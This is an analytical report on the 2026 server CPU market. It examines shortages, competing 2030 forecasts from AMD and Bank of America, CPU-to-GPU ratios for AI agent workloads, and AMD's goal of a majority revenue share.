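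Still, GPU shipments almost certainly grew faster than x86 server shipments, lowering the ratio of all x86 server CPUs to GPUs sold. Nvidia's data-center revenue rose by 110%, while x86 server shipments rose by about 20%. For GPU shipments to have grown by only 20% too, Nvidia's revenue per GPU would have had to rise by 75% in a year. Rubin systems are expensive, but they made up less than a fifth of data-center revenue in that quarter, so they are unlikely to explain such a rise.

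Su's forecast covered only the CPUs that serve AI, whose shipments could have grown quickly even though the total grew slowly. If all of Nvidia's data-center revenue came in at the same rate per GPU as Rubin, the company sold between 1 million and 1.5 million GPUs in the quarter. The true number is probably higher, because older GPUs cost less. Shipments of x86 server CPUs rose by about 1.35 million, or 20%, from a year earlier. Su had said in May that general-purpose demand was growing at a low double-digit rate. If ordinary servers accounted for 10 points of the 20% growth, AI accounted for the other 700,000 or so additional CPUs. That is roughly one for every two Nvidia GPUs, though the estimate is crude.

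The true ratio could be much higher or lower. The calculation omits the CPUs that AI was already using a year earlier and all Arm chips, including Amazon's Graviton and Nvidia's Vera. Counting these would raise the ratio. It also omits accelerators from Google, Amazon and AMD, which would lower it. With errors this large, the shipments are about as consistent with the industry installing one CPU for every two GPUs as with it installing one for every GPU.

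### Shortages

Server CPUs were in short supply before Su's forecast. In February, Intel told some Chinese customers to expect waits of up to six months for certain server CPUs, and AMD warned of eight to ten weeks, according to Evertiq's *Chinese customers face long waits for US-made server CPUs* (2026), which cites Reuters. Intel's server prices in China had risen by more than 10% on average, and the company was rationing two older generations of Xeon. In *It's not just memory anymore*, Sims (2026) cites a server maker whose waits had grown from two weeks to several months.

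Tech Times' *CPU Walkout Confirmed* (2026) reports that by mid-May, delays of eight to twelve weeks for AMD chips and up to six months for some Intel chips had spread beyond China, and that prices had risen by up to 20% since March. The article relies on Nikkei Asia and unnamed industry sources, and it gives little evidence for calling the shortage permanent, but its waiting times are close to those Reuters had reported.

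The causes are higher demand and limited manufacturing. AMD relies on the Taiwanese company TSMC to make its chips and has to compete for TSMC's capacity with other chip designers, including those that make accelerators. Intel has its own factories, and Tech Times reports that it shifted production from PC chips to Xeons. But TrendForce warned in the spring that too many chips from Intel's newest process were defective, which could delay mass production of its next two Xeon families until 2027. In late October, Intel's shares fell by more than 30% after a weak forecast and doubts about whether it could meet demand, Wheatley reports. Su said a few days later that AMD had secured the wafers, packaging and memory it needed.

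A CPU shortage would hold the CPU-to-GPU ratio below what operators want, so a low ratio in 2026 doesn't prove that Su was wrong about demand. But GPUs were also scarce. Kress said in November that demand for Nvidia's products far exceeded supply. The mix of chips that operators installed in 2026 therefore reflects what TSMC and Intel could make at least as much as it reflects demand from agent workloads.

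Ferreira (2026), in *AI server makers hike prices up to 45%*, reports that server makers raised prices months after customers had signed contracts, and that a memory shortage had tripled the cost of CPU servers with a lot of memory. Agents' sandboxes need these high-memory servers. If the price of a $300,000 CPU rack tripled to $900,000, it would rise from about 4–6% of the price of an NVL72 rack to 12–18%. Operators would then have more reason to pack sandboxes tightly or suspend them, and so to buy fewer CPUs. AMD would receive none of the price increase, since it doesn't sell the memory.

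### Early orders and old servers

Buyers who expect long waits tend to order early, and sometimes order more than they need. Hsiao (2026), in *Server CPUs are AI boom's next scarce commodity*, reported in July that Chinese cloud and internet companies were being pushed into long-term supply commitments. AMD's revenue counts chips it has shipped, including any that customers store instead of installing, but not unfilled orders. The research firms also count CPUs when AMD and Intel ship them, months before anyone can buy the finished server, so their third-quarter figures mostly cover CPUs that operators will install later.

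Mercury's analyst, Dean McCarron, thinks PC makers stockpiled chips in the second quarter of 2026. Shipments of laptop processors then fell by more than 10% in the third quarter, while server shipments were still growing. AMD also reported record "sell-through" to businesses in each of the first three quarters, which means that server makers and distributors were passing the chips on to final customers. Both facts suggest that stockpiling of server chips was limited, though a cloud company that buys directly from AMD could still be storing them.

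Replacement of old servers is harder to rule out. A company with a full data center and a fixed power supply can replace several old machines with each new one and get more computing from the same electricity. It would do so whether or not it used agents, and the purchase would look the same in AMD's accounts as one made to run agent sandboxes. The number of CPUs in such a data center may fall while AMD's sales rise. AMD doesn't report replacements and additions separately, so the strong business sales could be largely a delayed round of upgrades.

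## Forecasts of the server CPU market in 2030

In August 2026, AMD expected yearly sales of server CPUs to reach about $220 billion in 2030, and Bank of America expected $210.6 billion. Nine months earlier, AMD had forecast about $60 billion. Either of the new amounts could pay for one CPU per GPU only if accelerators sell for about eight times the price of the CPUs that serve them. At the list price of today's largest CPUs, it would buy about one CPU for every three accelerators.

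AMD's July slides show the server CPU market growing from about $26 billion in 2025 to about $220 billion in 2030. Su repeated the forecast on the August call, according to Wang's *AMD says server CPU market to hit US$220B by 2030* (2026). Bank of America writes its forecasts for clients, but CNBC reported them in March, Parameter in May, Invezz in June (*Nvidia, AMD, Arm stocks rally as BofA sees $170B agentic AI opportunity*) and Benzinga in August (*Everyone Is Chasing Nvidia*). Arm gave its own forecast in March, according to Kindig's *AI CPU Gold Rush* (2026). The market research firm Yole Group gives the lowest forecast in *Generative AI at the Core of a $372 Billion Data Center Processor* (2025).

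| Date | Forecaster | Market in 2030 | Starting point | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Yole Group | $35.6 billion | | |
| November 2025 | AMD | about $60 billion | $26 billion in 2025 | 18% |
| March 2026 | Bank of America, according to CNBC | $60 billion | $27 billion in 2025 | 17% |
| March 2026 | Arm | over $100 billion | $24 billion in 2025 | 33% |
| 5 May 2026 | AMD | more than $120 billion | $26 billion in 2025 | more than 35% |
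| Before 21 May 2026 | Bank of America | $110 billion | | |
| 21 May 2026 | Bank of America | $125 billion | $43 billion in 2026 | 31% |
| 11 June 2026 | Bank of America | more than $170 billion | $35.2 billion in 2025 | 37% |
| July and August 2026 | AMD | about $220 billion | $26 billion in 2025 | more than 50% |
| August 2026 | Bank of America | $210.6 billion | $61.4 billion in 2026 | 36% |

(The table uses AMD's July figure for 2025 in all of AMD's rows. Arm's forecast is for its fiscal year 2031, which is roughly calendar 2030.)

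Nvidia also has a figure of about $200 billion, but FactSet (2026) describes it as a long-term opportunity, without giving a year. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters in Taipei that the figure includes China (Chowdhry, 2026). It therefore describes a market Nvidia could eventually sell to, and can't be compared with the forecasts for 2030.

Expectations have risen quickly since Yole's forecast, which put the server CPU market in 2030 at almost exactly the size Bank of America thinks it had already reached in 2025. Yole's forecast for all data-center processors in 2030 was also low, at $372 billion, less than a quarter of what AMD now expects for CPUs and accelerators together. CPUs make up about 10% of Yole's total and 14% of AMD's, so the two companies disagree much more about the size of the AI boom than about the CPU's share of it.

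### The $60 billion attributed to Bank of America

In March 2026, CNBC reported that Bank of America expected the CPU market to grow from $27 billion in 2025 to $60 billion by 2030. InvestorPlace's *Everyone Chased GPU Stocks, but Now AI Is Turning Elsewhere* attributed the same figures to the bank that month.

AMD had published nearly the same forecast four months earlier, with nearly the same starting point and growth rate. The bank may have reached its forecast independently, or it may have quoted AMD's in a note to clients and CNBC mistook it for the bank's own. The $27 billion figure makes the second explanation a little more likely, because the bank's later notes put the 2025 market at $35.2 billion. Only AMD's $60 billion figure has a first-hand source, since Su gave it on the May call.

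The question has little effect on the current forecasts. By 21 May, AMD was forecasting a server CPU market of more than $120 billion in 2030, and the bank had revised its forecast to $110 billion and then to $125 billion.

### How the growth rates produce the totals

A forecast of this kind has two parts, a starting point and a growth rate. For five years of growth from 2025, the arithmetic is

market in 2030 = market in 2025 × (1 + growth rate)⁵.

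Starting from AMD's figure of $26 billion for 2025, the market would reach about $60 billion in 2030 at 18% annual growth, $117 billion at 35%, and $218 billion at 53%. AMD states its latest rate only as "more than 50%". Growth of exactly 50% would give $197 billion, which falls short of $220 billion by nearly the size of the whole 2025 market.

AMD can raise its forecast from $60 billion to $220 billion by changing only the growth rate. Bank of America also changed its starting point. In May it estimated the 2026 market at $43 billion and expected growth of 31% a year after that, and in August it raised these figures to $61.4 billion and 36%. The German finance site finanzen.net, in *Aktien von AMD, NVIDIA, Intel und Arm im Fokus*, gives the previous growth rate as 30%. If that rate also applies from 2026, the June forecast of $170 billion implies a 2026 market of about $60 billion.

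Between 21 May and 11 June, the bank seems to have raised its current-year estimate by about $17 billion and left later growth almost unchanged. In August it did the reverse. A likely reason for the June change is Nvidia's expected CPU revenue of nearly $20 billion in its fiscal year ending in January 2027. According to Tom's Hardware's *Analyst says Nvidia poised to capture two thirds of the x86 server*, that sum includes the CPUs inside Nvidia's GPU racks. If the bank had left most of it out in May, adding it would account for the whole revision. The June forecast would then reflect one supplier's sales plan more than any new finding about agents.

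Benzinga and finanzen.net both describe $210.6 billion as nearly five times the 2025 market of about $35 billion, but it is about six times. "Nearly five" fits the June forecast and was probably carried over from the earlier note.

The bank's figures imply growth of 74% in 2026 and about half that rate afterwards. If AMD's figure of $26 billion also grew by 74% in 2026, it would then have to grow by 48% a year to reach $220 billion in 2030. AMD is therefore more optimistic than the bank about growth after 2026, for which there is no evidence yet.

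### What each forecaster counts

Even for 2025, which is over, estimates of the market range from $24 billion to $35 billion, partly because forecasters include different things.

AMD's market forecasts cover chips. In the transcript from AMD (2025), finance chief Jean Hu told a Barclays conference in December 2025 that they cover the "silicon addressable market opportunity for AMD". For the data center, that means accelerators (including the custom ones that cloud companies design), CPUs, and the networking that joins GPUs into one system. The Next Platform (2025) adds that AMD includes the memory packaged with a GPU, because AMD buys it and resells it. The forecasts exclude a server's separate memory, boards and casing. When an operator pays $300,000 for a CPU rack, only the CPUs in it count toward the $220 billion.

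Bank of America includes Arm-based CPUs such as Nvidia's Vera, Amazon's Graviton, Google's Axion and Microsoft's Cobalt. Amazon, Google and Microsoft don't sell their CPUs as chips, so the bank has to assign them a value. If AMD leaves such chips out, that probably explains much of the $9 billion gap between the bank's figure for 2025 and AMD's. It can't explain all of it, because Tom's Hardware puts the market for x86 server CPUs alone at about $30 billion, already more than AMD's total.

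The same difference in scope makes the gap between AMD's forecast for 2030 and the bank's look smaller than it is. The bank expects custom designs to make up about 9% of its $210.6 billion. Without them, its forecast is $192 billion, $28 billion below AMD's.

### Where the figures come from

AMD has published neither the customer forecasts nor the workload analysis behind its figures. Futurum's *AMD Advancing AI 2026* (2026) describes the July increase as more credible than the usual keynote figure because AMD drew on its work with OpenAI and Anthropic, which use the computing themselves.

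That is a fair point, but these two companies are also among the most committed to agents, and a bank or a retailer may need far fewer CPUs per GPU. Customers' forecasts are also least reliable in a shortage. A cloud company that fears a six-month wait has good reason to give AMD, Intel and Nvidia each a generous estimate for the same future servers. If each supplier then adds up its customers' estimates, each will overestimate the market.

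Bank of America's forecasts are not an independent check on AMD's. Vivek Arya, who writes them, asked Su on 5 May whether CPU growth was extra business. On 21 May, the bank raised its forecast to $125 billion and argued that AI spending was expanding beyond GPUs rather than shifting away from them, according to Invezz's *2 chip stocks BofA says will win next phase* (2026). Hu repeated AMD's $120 billion forecast at the bank's technology conference on 2 June, Stocktwits reported. The following week, after talks with executives and customers at the conference, the bank raised its forecast to $170 billion. It raised the forecast again in August, after AMD's $220 billion forecast and second-quarter results.

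AMD and the bank may have influenced each other, since the bank's forecast in June was about $50 billion higher than AMD's. But the similarity between the $220 billion and $210.6 billion forecasts is mainly evidence that both had heard from many of the same people. Arya also names AMD as the bank's top choice among CPU stocks.

### Whether the money would buy one CPU per GPU

A forecast in dollars implies a CPU-to-GPU ratio once one knows the prices:

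CPUs per accelerator = (CPU spending ÷ accelerator spending) × (accelerator price ÷ CPU price).

AMD's July slides put accelerator sales in 2030 at about $1.4 trillion. They show Su's three kinds of CPU demand without a figure for any of them. Hu expected agents to account for the majority, while Bank of America forecasts $90 billion for agents out of a total of $210.6 billion, or 43%. Half of AMD's $220 billion forecast, or $110 billion, is a reasonable estimate between the two. The first fraction in the formula is then 0.079, so the agents' CPUs alone would match the accelerators in number if an average accelerator cost 12.7 times as much as an average CPU.

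Prices for server CPUs vary widely. AMD's list price is $14,904 for its 256-core Venice and $11,988 for its 192-core Turin, in orders of 1,000. Intel charges $13,955 for its 128-core Xeon 6980P. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia is on course to deliver 4 million Vera CPUs in the fiscal year in which it expects $20 billion of CPU revenue. That comes to about $5,000 each, or somewhat less if part of the revenue comes from older Grace chips. Sharma estimates that the average price across all of AMD's server CPUs was only $1,547 in the second quarter.

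The price of an NVL72 rack gives an upper limit for the average price of an accelerator. A rack costs an estimated $5 million to $7.8 million, or $69,000 to $108,000 per GPU, including the CPUs, the networking and the rack itself. AMD's $1.4 trillion figure also covers custom accelerators, which probably cost their owners less than Nvidia's GPUs. The table therefore uses three assumed average prices.

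| Average price of an agent CPU | Accelerators at $20,000 | Accelerators at $40,000 | Accelerators at $60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,547 (AMD's average in mid-2026) | 1.02 | 2.03 | 3.05 |
| $5,000 (Nvidia Vera, estimated) | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.94 |
| $11,988 (192-core Turin, list price) | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| $14,904 (256-core Venice, list price) | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.32 |

The same $110 billion can buy anywhere from one agent CPU for every nine or ten accelerators to three per accelerator. Head nodes add a quarter of a CPU per GPU in a Helios rack and half a CPU per GPU in an NVL72. But if CPUs are expensive, the cost of head nodes would leave less than half of the $220 billion for agents.

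Treating all the CPUs that serve AI as one group is safer. Even if general-purpose CPUs made up the entire $26 billion market in 2025, growth at Su's low double-digit rate, say 12% a year, would bring their sales to only $46 billion in 2030. That would leave $174 billion for head nodes and agents, and a ratio of one CPU per accelerator would then require accelerators to cost eight times as much as CPUs.

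If accelerators cost $40,000, the CPUs could cost about $5,000 each, roughly the price of a Vera. If the CPUs were the largest Venice model at list price, accelerators would have to average $120,000, which is more than a GPU's share of the highest price estimate for an entire NVL72 rack. Large customers surely pay less than list price, but with accelerators at $40,000 they would need a two-thirds discount on that Venice.

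Counting cores instead of chips removes most of this difference. Vera costs about $57 per core and the largest Venice $58, although the largest Venice costs three times as much per chip. At $58 per core, $174 billion buys 3 billion cores. If the operators also buy 35 million accelerators at $40,000 each, there are about 86 cores per accelerator, roughly the number in one Vera or a third of the largest Venice. This is also the lower end of the range that Nenni recommends, but the match depends on the assumed accelerator price. AMD's forecast is thus compatible with a large rise in CPU computing per GPU, whether it comes from many chips or few.

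Bank of America expects the CPU-to-GPU ratio to go from 1:4 in the training era to 1:2 for inference and eventually close to 1:1. *GPU獨霸將變天*, an article on the Taiwanese news site Anue (鉅亨網), reports that in June the bank expected one CPU per GPU or more by 2030. The bank's market forecast, which allots $90 billion to head nodes and $90 billion to agent CPUs, can be used to check that ratio. If both kinds cost the same per chip, there will be one agent CPU for each head-node CPU. NVL72 racks have one head-node CPU for every two GPUs, so if all the racks were NVL72s, there would be one CPU per GPU in total. If they were all Helios racks, there would be one for every two GPUs.

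The bank's dollar forecast is therefore consistent with its ratio if most operators buy Nvidia's design. But an analyst may well have calculated the dollar figure from the ratio, by multiplying an expected number of GPUs by an assumed number of CPUs per GPU, in which case their agreement isn't evidence that either is right. The head-node share is also surprisingly large, since Su had described head nodes as a smaller business than the others. According to Parameter, the bank expected in May that the next generation of AI servers would have nearly one Vera CPU per GPU, whereas the NVL72 has one CPU for every two GPUs. If the bank carried that assumption into its August forecast, its $90 billion for head nodes is too high.

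By AMD's figures, customers spent 13 cents on server CPUs for every dollar they spent on accelerators in 2025, and will spend 16 cents in 2030. That increase is small, so the shift towards AI has to happen within the CPU market, with work for agents outgrowing work such as websites and payroll. If a quarter of the $26 billion spent on server CPUs in 2025 served AI, spending on AI CPUs per dollar of accelerators will rise about fourfold by 2030. At constant relative prices, that is enough to go from one CPU per four GPUs to one per GPU. If half of the 2025 spending already served AI, the rise is only about twofold, which gives slightly more than one CPU per two GPUs.

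### Additional spending or diverted spending

Arya asked Su whether customers would have bought more GPUs if agents hadn't needed so many CPUs. Su answered that the growth in CPUs was "largely additive" to spending on accelerators. GPU sales will almost certainly rise along with CPU sales in a fast-growing market, so a rise in both would not settle Arya's question.

The best argument for Su's view is that agents also create work for GPUs, because every tool call leads to another request to the model. Market prices in the summer of 2026 supported this. According to finanzen.net, Bank of America pointed out that GPU rents and memory prices were near record levels and concluded that computing of every kind was scarce. If CPU purchases had been cutting into demand for GPUs, GPU rents should have fallen. Morgan (2026), in *The Money AMD Is Chasing With Its Rackscale AI System Roadmaps*, also found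 that prices for CPUs, GPUs, memory and network parts were rising because demand exceeded supply. But he warned that AI companies might build all this capacity and find too few users for it.

Forecasts for the two markets have also risen together. In December 2025, Hu put AMD's estimate of the whole data-center market at more than $1 trillion, and by July the forecast for accelerators alone was $1.4 trillion. Between May and August, Bank of America raised its CPU forecast by about $86 billion and its forecast for data-center systems from the $1.7 trillion in *AI data center market to hit $1.7 trillion in 2030* to $2.2 trillion, so its forecast for the rest of the market rose by far more than its CPU forecast. These figures show that AMD and the bank expect additional spending and assume it in their models, but they are not evidence that customers will spend that way.

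The first problem with the claim is power. At a site with a fixed power supply, one CPU per GPU means about 12% fewer GPUs, even with Arm's racks. CPU spending can then be additional only if operators find more electricity or put the CPUs in older buildings with spare power. Su told analysts on AMD's May call that data-center construction was tight but that much more power was coming online in 2027, so she seems to expect this limit to loosen.

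Budgets may be a harder limit. In October, Bank of America forecast total data-center spending of $2.93 trillion in 2030, up from $1 trillion in 2026, according to CNA's *Data center spending to more than double to $2.1 trillion by 2028*. The bank estimated that construction costs $49 million per megawatt, including $31.4 million, or 64%, for servers. At that share, servers would account for about $1.9 trillion of the 2030 total. AMD's forecasts for CPUs and accelerators add up to $1.62 trillion, which would leave only about $260 billion for the servers' own memory, storage, boards and power supplies, and for the profits of the companies that assemble them.

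That seems too little, given what memory costs. Asianet Newsable's *US Semiconductor Market Seen Nearly Doubling By 2030, BofA Says* reports that TrendForce expects memory and flash storage to take 68% of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2027, up from 47% in 2026. Everything else would shrink from 53% of the budget to 32%. A cloud company would have to raise its total spending by 66% in one year to keep the amount for everything else the same, but the bank's forecast for the whole industry implies growth of about 45%. The comparison is rough, because TrendForce counts the memory packaged with GPUs as memory, while AMD counts it as part of the accelerator. Even so, AMD's two forecasts are hard to reconcile with the bank's spending forecast. Either customers will spend more than the bank expects, or AMD's figure for CPUs or accelerators is too high.

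Even if budgets are limited, GPUs would lose only a modest amount of spending. AMD's CPU forecast rose by $160 billion between November and July. If customers took all of that from accelerators, they would spend $1.4 trillion on accelerators instead of $1.56 trillion, or about 10% less. Bank of America similarly expects the CPU share of data-center systems to rise only from about 7% in 2024 and 2025 to about 10% in 2030. Su's "largely" therefore probably holds for the industry as a whole, though an operator that is short of power may have to choose between CPUs and GPUs.

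AMD has less at stake in the answer because it sells both chips. Its share of the CPU market is far larger than its share of the accelerator market, so a dollar spent on CPUs is more likely to go to AMD than a dollar spent on accelerators. A shift in spending toward CPUs would also help its profits. Hu told analysts in May that AMD's new MI450 GPUs would earn a gross margin below the company's average, while growth in server CPUs would raise that average. Nvidia has more to lose from such a shift, which may be one reason it now sells CPUs on their own.

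## AMD's target of more than half the server CPU market

AMD aims to earn more than half of all server CPU revenue by 2030. In the first quarter of 2026, it earned 46% of the combined server CPU revenue of AMD and Intel. Its share is between a quarter and a third if the market also includes CPUs from Nvidia and Arm and those that cloud companies design for themselves. Half of the market AMD forecasts for 2030 would be worth about $110 billion a year.

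### How AMD defines the target

AMD set the target at a meeting with financial analysts on 11 November 2025. AMD (2025) listed "more than 50% server CPU revenue market share" among its goals for the next three to five years. The target is a share of revenue rather than of chips sold, and AMD aims to reach it between late 2028 and late 2030.

On the May 2026 call, Buchalter asked Su how confident she still was in the target. He pointed out that Intel's supply seemed to be improving and that Arm-based CPUs, both those on general sale and those that cloud companies design, were gaining momentum. Su said she felt "really good" about the opportunity to reach "a greater than 50% share of that market", according to AMD's transcript. She was presumably referring to the $120 billion market she had just described.

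Neither statement defines the market. AMD shows its progress with estimates from Mercury Research, which Su cited in her November slides (AMD, 2025) and AMD cited again in July (AMD, 2026). Those estimates cover only x86 chips (Tom's Hardware, *AMD reaches 46% of server x86 CPU revenue*, 2026), so they leave out Nvidia's Vera, Amazon's Graviton and every other Arm-based CPU.

The target can therefore mean earning more than Intel, or earning more than all other suppliers combined. Su's answer in May suggests the second, because Buchalter had named Arm-based chips as a threat and she didn't exclude them. But if AMD announces that it has reached 50%, it will probably be using Mercury's count, which only requires AMD to earn more than Intel.

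### 46% of the revenue from 33% of the chips

In the first quarter of 2026, AMD had 46.2% of x86 server CPU revenue but only 33.2% of shipments, and Intel had the rest. These shares imply that the average AMD chip sold for about 1.7 times as much as the average Intel chip. Tom's Hardware attributes the gap to AMD's higher prices and to the popularity of its models with many cores.

Much of the gap comes from what the two companies count as a server chip. *Intel's CPU Market Share Falls To 31-Year Low* (Martin, 2026) reports that Intel's data-center figures include CPUs for networking and storage equipment, while AMD's figures exclude its own chips of this kind. Mercury's Dean McCarron therefore makes a second comparison, limited to EPYC and Intel's main server line, Xeon SP. On that measure, AMD had 46.4% of units in the second quarter, according to *AMD Hits Record x86 Market Share To Cut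 Into Intel's Chip Lead* (Lilly, 2026).

| Quarter | AMD's revenue share | AMD's unit share | Unit share, EPYC and Xeon SP only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | 39.5% | 27.8% | |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 41.3% | 28.8% | |
| First quarter of 2026 | 46.2% | 33.2% | 43.5% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | | 34.5% | 46.4% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | | 35.5% | 46.8% |

(The revenue shares for 2025 come from HotHardware's *AMD Surges To 36% Desktop CPU Share*. The 43.5% follows from the gain of 2.9 points that Martin reports for the second quarter.)

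The 46.2% in the second column is AMD's share of revenue, and the 46.4% in the last column is its share of chips. On the narrower count, which excludes Intel's smaller chips, AMD's price lead mostly disappears. In the first quarter, AMD had 43.5% of the chips and at least 46.2% of the revenue, so its average price was only about 11% above that of a Xeon SP. The lead would be somewhat larger if the revenue from Intel's smaller chips were also excluded. If all 2.9 million chips AMD shipped in the third quarter were EPYCs, these smaller chips made up nearly 2 million of the 5.2 million Intel shipped.

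Press reports on Mercury's data for the latest two quarters include unit shares but not revenue shares. If the average AMD chip still cost 1.7 times as much as the average Intel chip, AMD's revenue share was about 47.6% in the second quarter and 48.7% in the third. At that price ratio, AMD needs 36.7% of units to earn half the revenue, 1.2 points more than it had in the third quarter. It gained about a point in each of the last two quarters, so it could earn more than Intel from server CPUs by early 2027.

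However, Intel's prices seem to be catching up with AMD's. In the second quarter, AMD's shipments grew by about 50% from a year earlier and its server revenue by 73%, so its revenue per chip rose by about 14%. Intel's shipments grew by about 8% and its data-center revenue by 59%, so its revenue per chip rose by 47%. Intel's data-center group also sells other products, so the 47% isn't purely a price increase. But if Intel did narrow the price gap, the 47.6% figure is too high, and AMD needs more than 36.7% of units to reach its target.

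### What half the market would be worth

AMD has never changed the target percentage, but its forecast of the 2030 market has grown since November 2025. Half of that market was worth $30 billion a year in the first forecast, $60 billion in the May forecast, and $110 billion in the latest.

AMD doesn't publish its server CPU revenue in dollars, but its growth rates allow an estimate for 2026. Sharma put second-quarter revenue at $3.9 billion. On the May call, Arcuri calculated that AMD's guidance implied a rise of 25% to 30% from the first quarter. Together, these figures put first-quarter revenue at about $3 billion.

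AMD's server CPU sales grew 73% in the second quarter of 2026, which implies sales of about $2.25 billion in the same quarter of 2025. Sales set a new record in the third quarter of 2025 and more than doubled a year later, so they were at least $4.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If fourth-quarter sales only match the third quarter's, the total for 2026 will be about $16 billion. This estimate is probably low, since Su expected data-center growth to accelerate.

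| AMD's forecast for 2030 | Half of it | Multiple of AMD's 2026 revenue | Growth needed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| About $60 billion | $30 billion | 1.9 | 17% |
| More than $120 billion | $60 billion | 3.8 | 39% |
| About $220 billion | $110 billion | 6.9 | 62% |

If AMD's server revenue doubles in 2027, as Su expects, it will reach about $32 billion, more than half of the 2030 market that AMD had forecast a year earlier. It would then have to grow by about 51% a year for another three years to reach $110 billion.

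The $16 billion also allows a rough estimate of AMD's share of the whole market. If AMD earned about 47% of x86 revenue over the year, all x86 server CPUs brought in about $34 billion. Nvidia expects nearly $20 billion from CPUs in a fiscal year that almost matches 2026. Adding only Nvidia's revenue brings the total to about $54 billion, and AMD's share would be about 30%. Bank of America estimates the 2026 market at $61.4 billion, which also includes the cloud companies' own chips, and AMD's share of that would be 26%.

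It is also unclear whether AMD's forecast includes Nvidia's Vera CPUs. If the market grew 53% every year, it would go from $26 billion in 2025 to about $40 billion in 2026. AMD's $16 billion and Nvidia's $20 billion would leave only $4 billion for Intel, which earns more from server CPUs than AMD does. So either AMD leaves Vera out of its forecast, or the market grew much faster in 2026 than AMD expects it to grow later. AMD's target is much easier to reach if Vera is left out.

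The distinction matters even more in 2030. In June, Bank of America forecast a $170 billion server CPU market that year, with Intel selling more than $40 billion, about a quarter of the total. AMD would need slightly more than Intel's $40 billion to lead in x86, but $85 billion to have half of the whole market. If AMD and Intel sold those amounts and in-house designs took 9%, as the bank assumed in August, about $30 billion would be left for Nvidia, Arm and everyone else. But Nvidia expects its CPU revenue to more than double in its next fiscal year, to about $40 billion. AMD can't have half of the 2030 market unless Nvidia's CPU sales later fall or Intel sells much less than the bank expects.

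### Intel's recovery

AMD took share while Intel was short of chips. TweakTown's *AMD hits an all-time high x86 CPU market share record* (2026) reports that Intel's server shipments were roughly flat in the first quarter while the market grew by more than 10%. Some customers presumably wanted Xeons but bought EPYCs because they could get them sooner, and they may go back to Intel when it can deliver.

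The third quarter showed some sign of this. Tom's Hardware reports that Intel apparently shipped many more Xeon SPs, and that AMD's share of combined EPYC and Xeon SP units rose by only 0.4 points, after average gains of 3 points in the previous three quarters. AMD would pass half of these units in early 2027 if it gained 3 points a quarter, but would take two years at 0.4 points. One quarter is too little to show which pace will last, especially as Intel's supply is still in doubt.

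Martin writes that Intel has also reportedly signed ten long-term supply agreements for CPUs, including one with Google. An executive at an American company that builds both Intel and AMD systems told Martin that Intel's sales teams had become more active, after a period in which AMD got more of the executive's attention.

Su didn't address Intel's supply directly when Buchalter raised it. She pointed to AMD's share gains, to Venice, the next generation of EPYC, and to work with customers on the chips that will follow it. AMD has since begun shipping Venice, and server makers have committed to more than 240 models with it, 20% more than for Turin, according to Kovar. AMD also added dozens of first-time business customers in the third quarter. Su's answer is a good one if customers choose AMD for its products, but these figures don't show how many chose it because Intel couldn't supply them.

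### CPUs inside Nvidia's racks

Vera poses a different problem because most buyers don't choose it separately. The NVL72 rack comes with Vera CPUs built in, so AMD can't win those sockets however good its chips are. AMD's Helios rack likewise excludes Nvidia's CPUs, but Nvidia sells far more GPUs. AMD sold about 159,000 GPUs in the second quarter, which would need about 40,000 head-node CPUs at Helios's ratio. Nvidia sold 1 million or more in the third quarter, which would need at least 500,000 CPUs if they were all in NVL72 racks.

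They aren't all in such racks, and AMD can still compete to supply the CPUs for ordinary GPU servers. Its July slides describe tests of an EPYC chip as the host for an Nvidia B200. AMD is also designing CPUs specifically for this job. Verano, which Su called AMD's first EPYC built for AI infrastructure, will go into the version of Helios planned for 2027, and Ferrara into the 2028 version. Su said in November that AMD had won large head-node orders from several model developers and cloud companies. AMD has the best chance with companies that design an accelerator but no CPU, because they have to buy the CPU from somebody. OpenAI's order of CPUs for its own accelerators is an example.

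Nvidia's standalone Vera also competes for the sockets in separate CPU racks. AMD can offer more cores per chip there, and a customer can refuse Vera and still buy Nvidia's GPUs. AMD can therefore compete with Vera much more strongly in separate racks than in head nodes.

### Arm's CPU and the cloud companies' own

Su answers the other two threats by pointing to AMD's range of CPUs for different kinds of work. On the May call, she called Arm "a good architecture" but described the Arm-based chips on the market as "point products", each made for a narrow purpose. In the July slides, AMD extends its planned range to 2028, with one version of its next generation for head nodes, one for agents' sandboxes and two for general servers.

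AMD does offer a range of CPUs, which probably helps it with customers that want one supplier. But if different work needs different CPUs, a large customer can just as well buy them from different companies. Su expects big cloud companies to use both x86 and Arm. Meta already does something similar. It buys AMD's Helios and is the first customer for Arm's AGI CPU. Su's argument is a reason to expect AMD to keep selling to such customers, but not to expect it to get more than half of their spending.

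Arm's own chip is so far the smallest of these threats. In a note on its launch, Burke put Arm's opportunity in CPUs at $15 billion, which would be 7% of AMD's $220 billion market. Arm also earns money when other companies use its designs, so its effect on AMD's share goes beyond sales of its own chip. TweakTown reports that shipments of Arm-based server CPUs nearly doubled in the first quarter, a gain missing from Mercury's share figures because they cover only x86 chips.

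Su told Seymore that cloud companies with their own CPUs still buy "lots of CPUs" from outside suppliers, and there is evidence for that. By the first quarter, cloud companies offered more than 1,600 types of rented server based on EPYC, nearly 50% more than a year earlier. This is weak evidence of sales, because a cloud company can list a type that few customers rent. Google has its own CPU and still agreed to buy Intel's, although that agreement isn't evidence of demand for AMD's.

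Measuring share by revenue also understates the importance of in-house chips. Amazon pays for the design and manufacture of a Graviton but not for a supplier's profit, so the same computing adds less to the market's total than if Amazon bought it from AMD. Amazon plans to use at least 52,000 Graviton5 chips for agents, and replacing them with 192-core Turins would cost at least $620 million at list price. In AMD's own July tests, Graviton5 was slightly ahead of that Turin in video encoding, 8% behind in a database test and far behind in three other tests, so the two are close substitutes for some work.

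Businesses that run their own servers are a safer market for AMD. Much of their software runs only on x86, and a bank or retailer may see no reason to do the work of moving it to Arm. Intel is the only other large supplier of x86 server CPUs. But AMD expects general-purpose computing to grow much more slowly than agent work, so sales to these businesses alone won't give AMD half of a $220 billion market.

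### Whether parity raises AMD's share

A move toward one CPU per GPU would help AMD in data centers full of Nvidia's GPUs. Nvidia's NVL72 rack has one CPU for every two GPUs, and all of those CPUs are Nvidia's own Vera. At one CPU per GPU, half the CPUs would be in separate servers, which any supplier can provide. The same move would help AMD's rivals in data centers full of AMD's Helios racks. Those racks have one AMD CPU for every four GPUs, so three quarters of the CPUs needed to reach one per GPU would be open to other suppliers.

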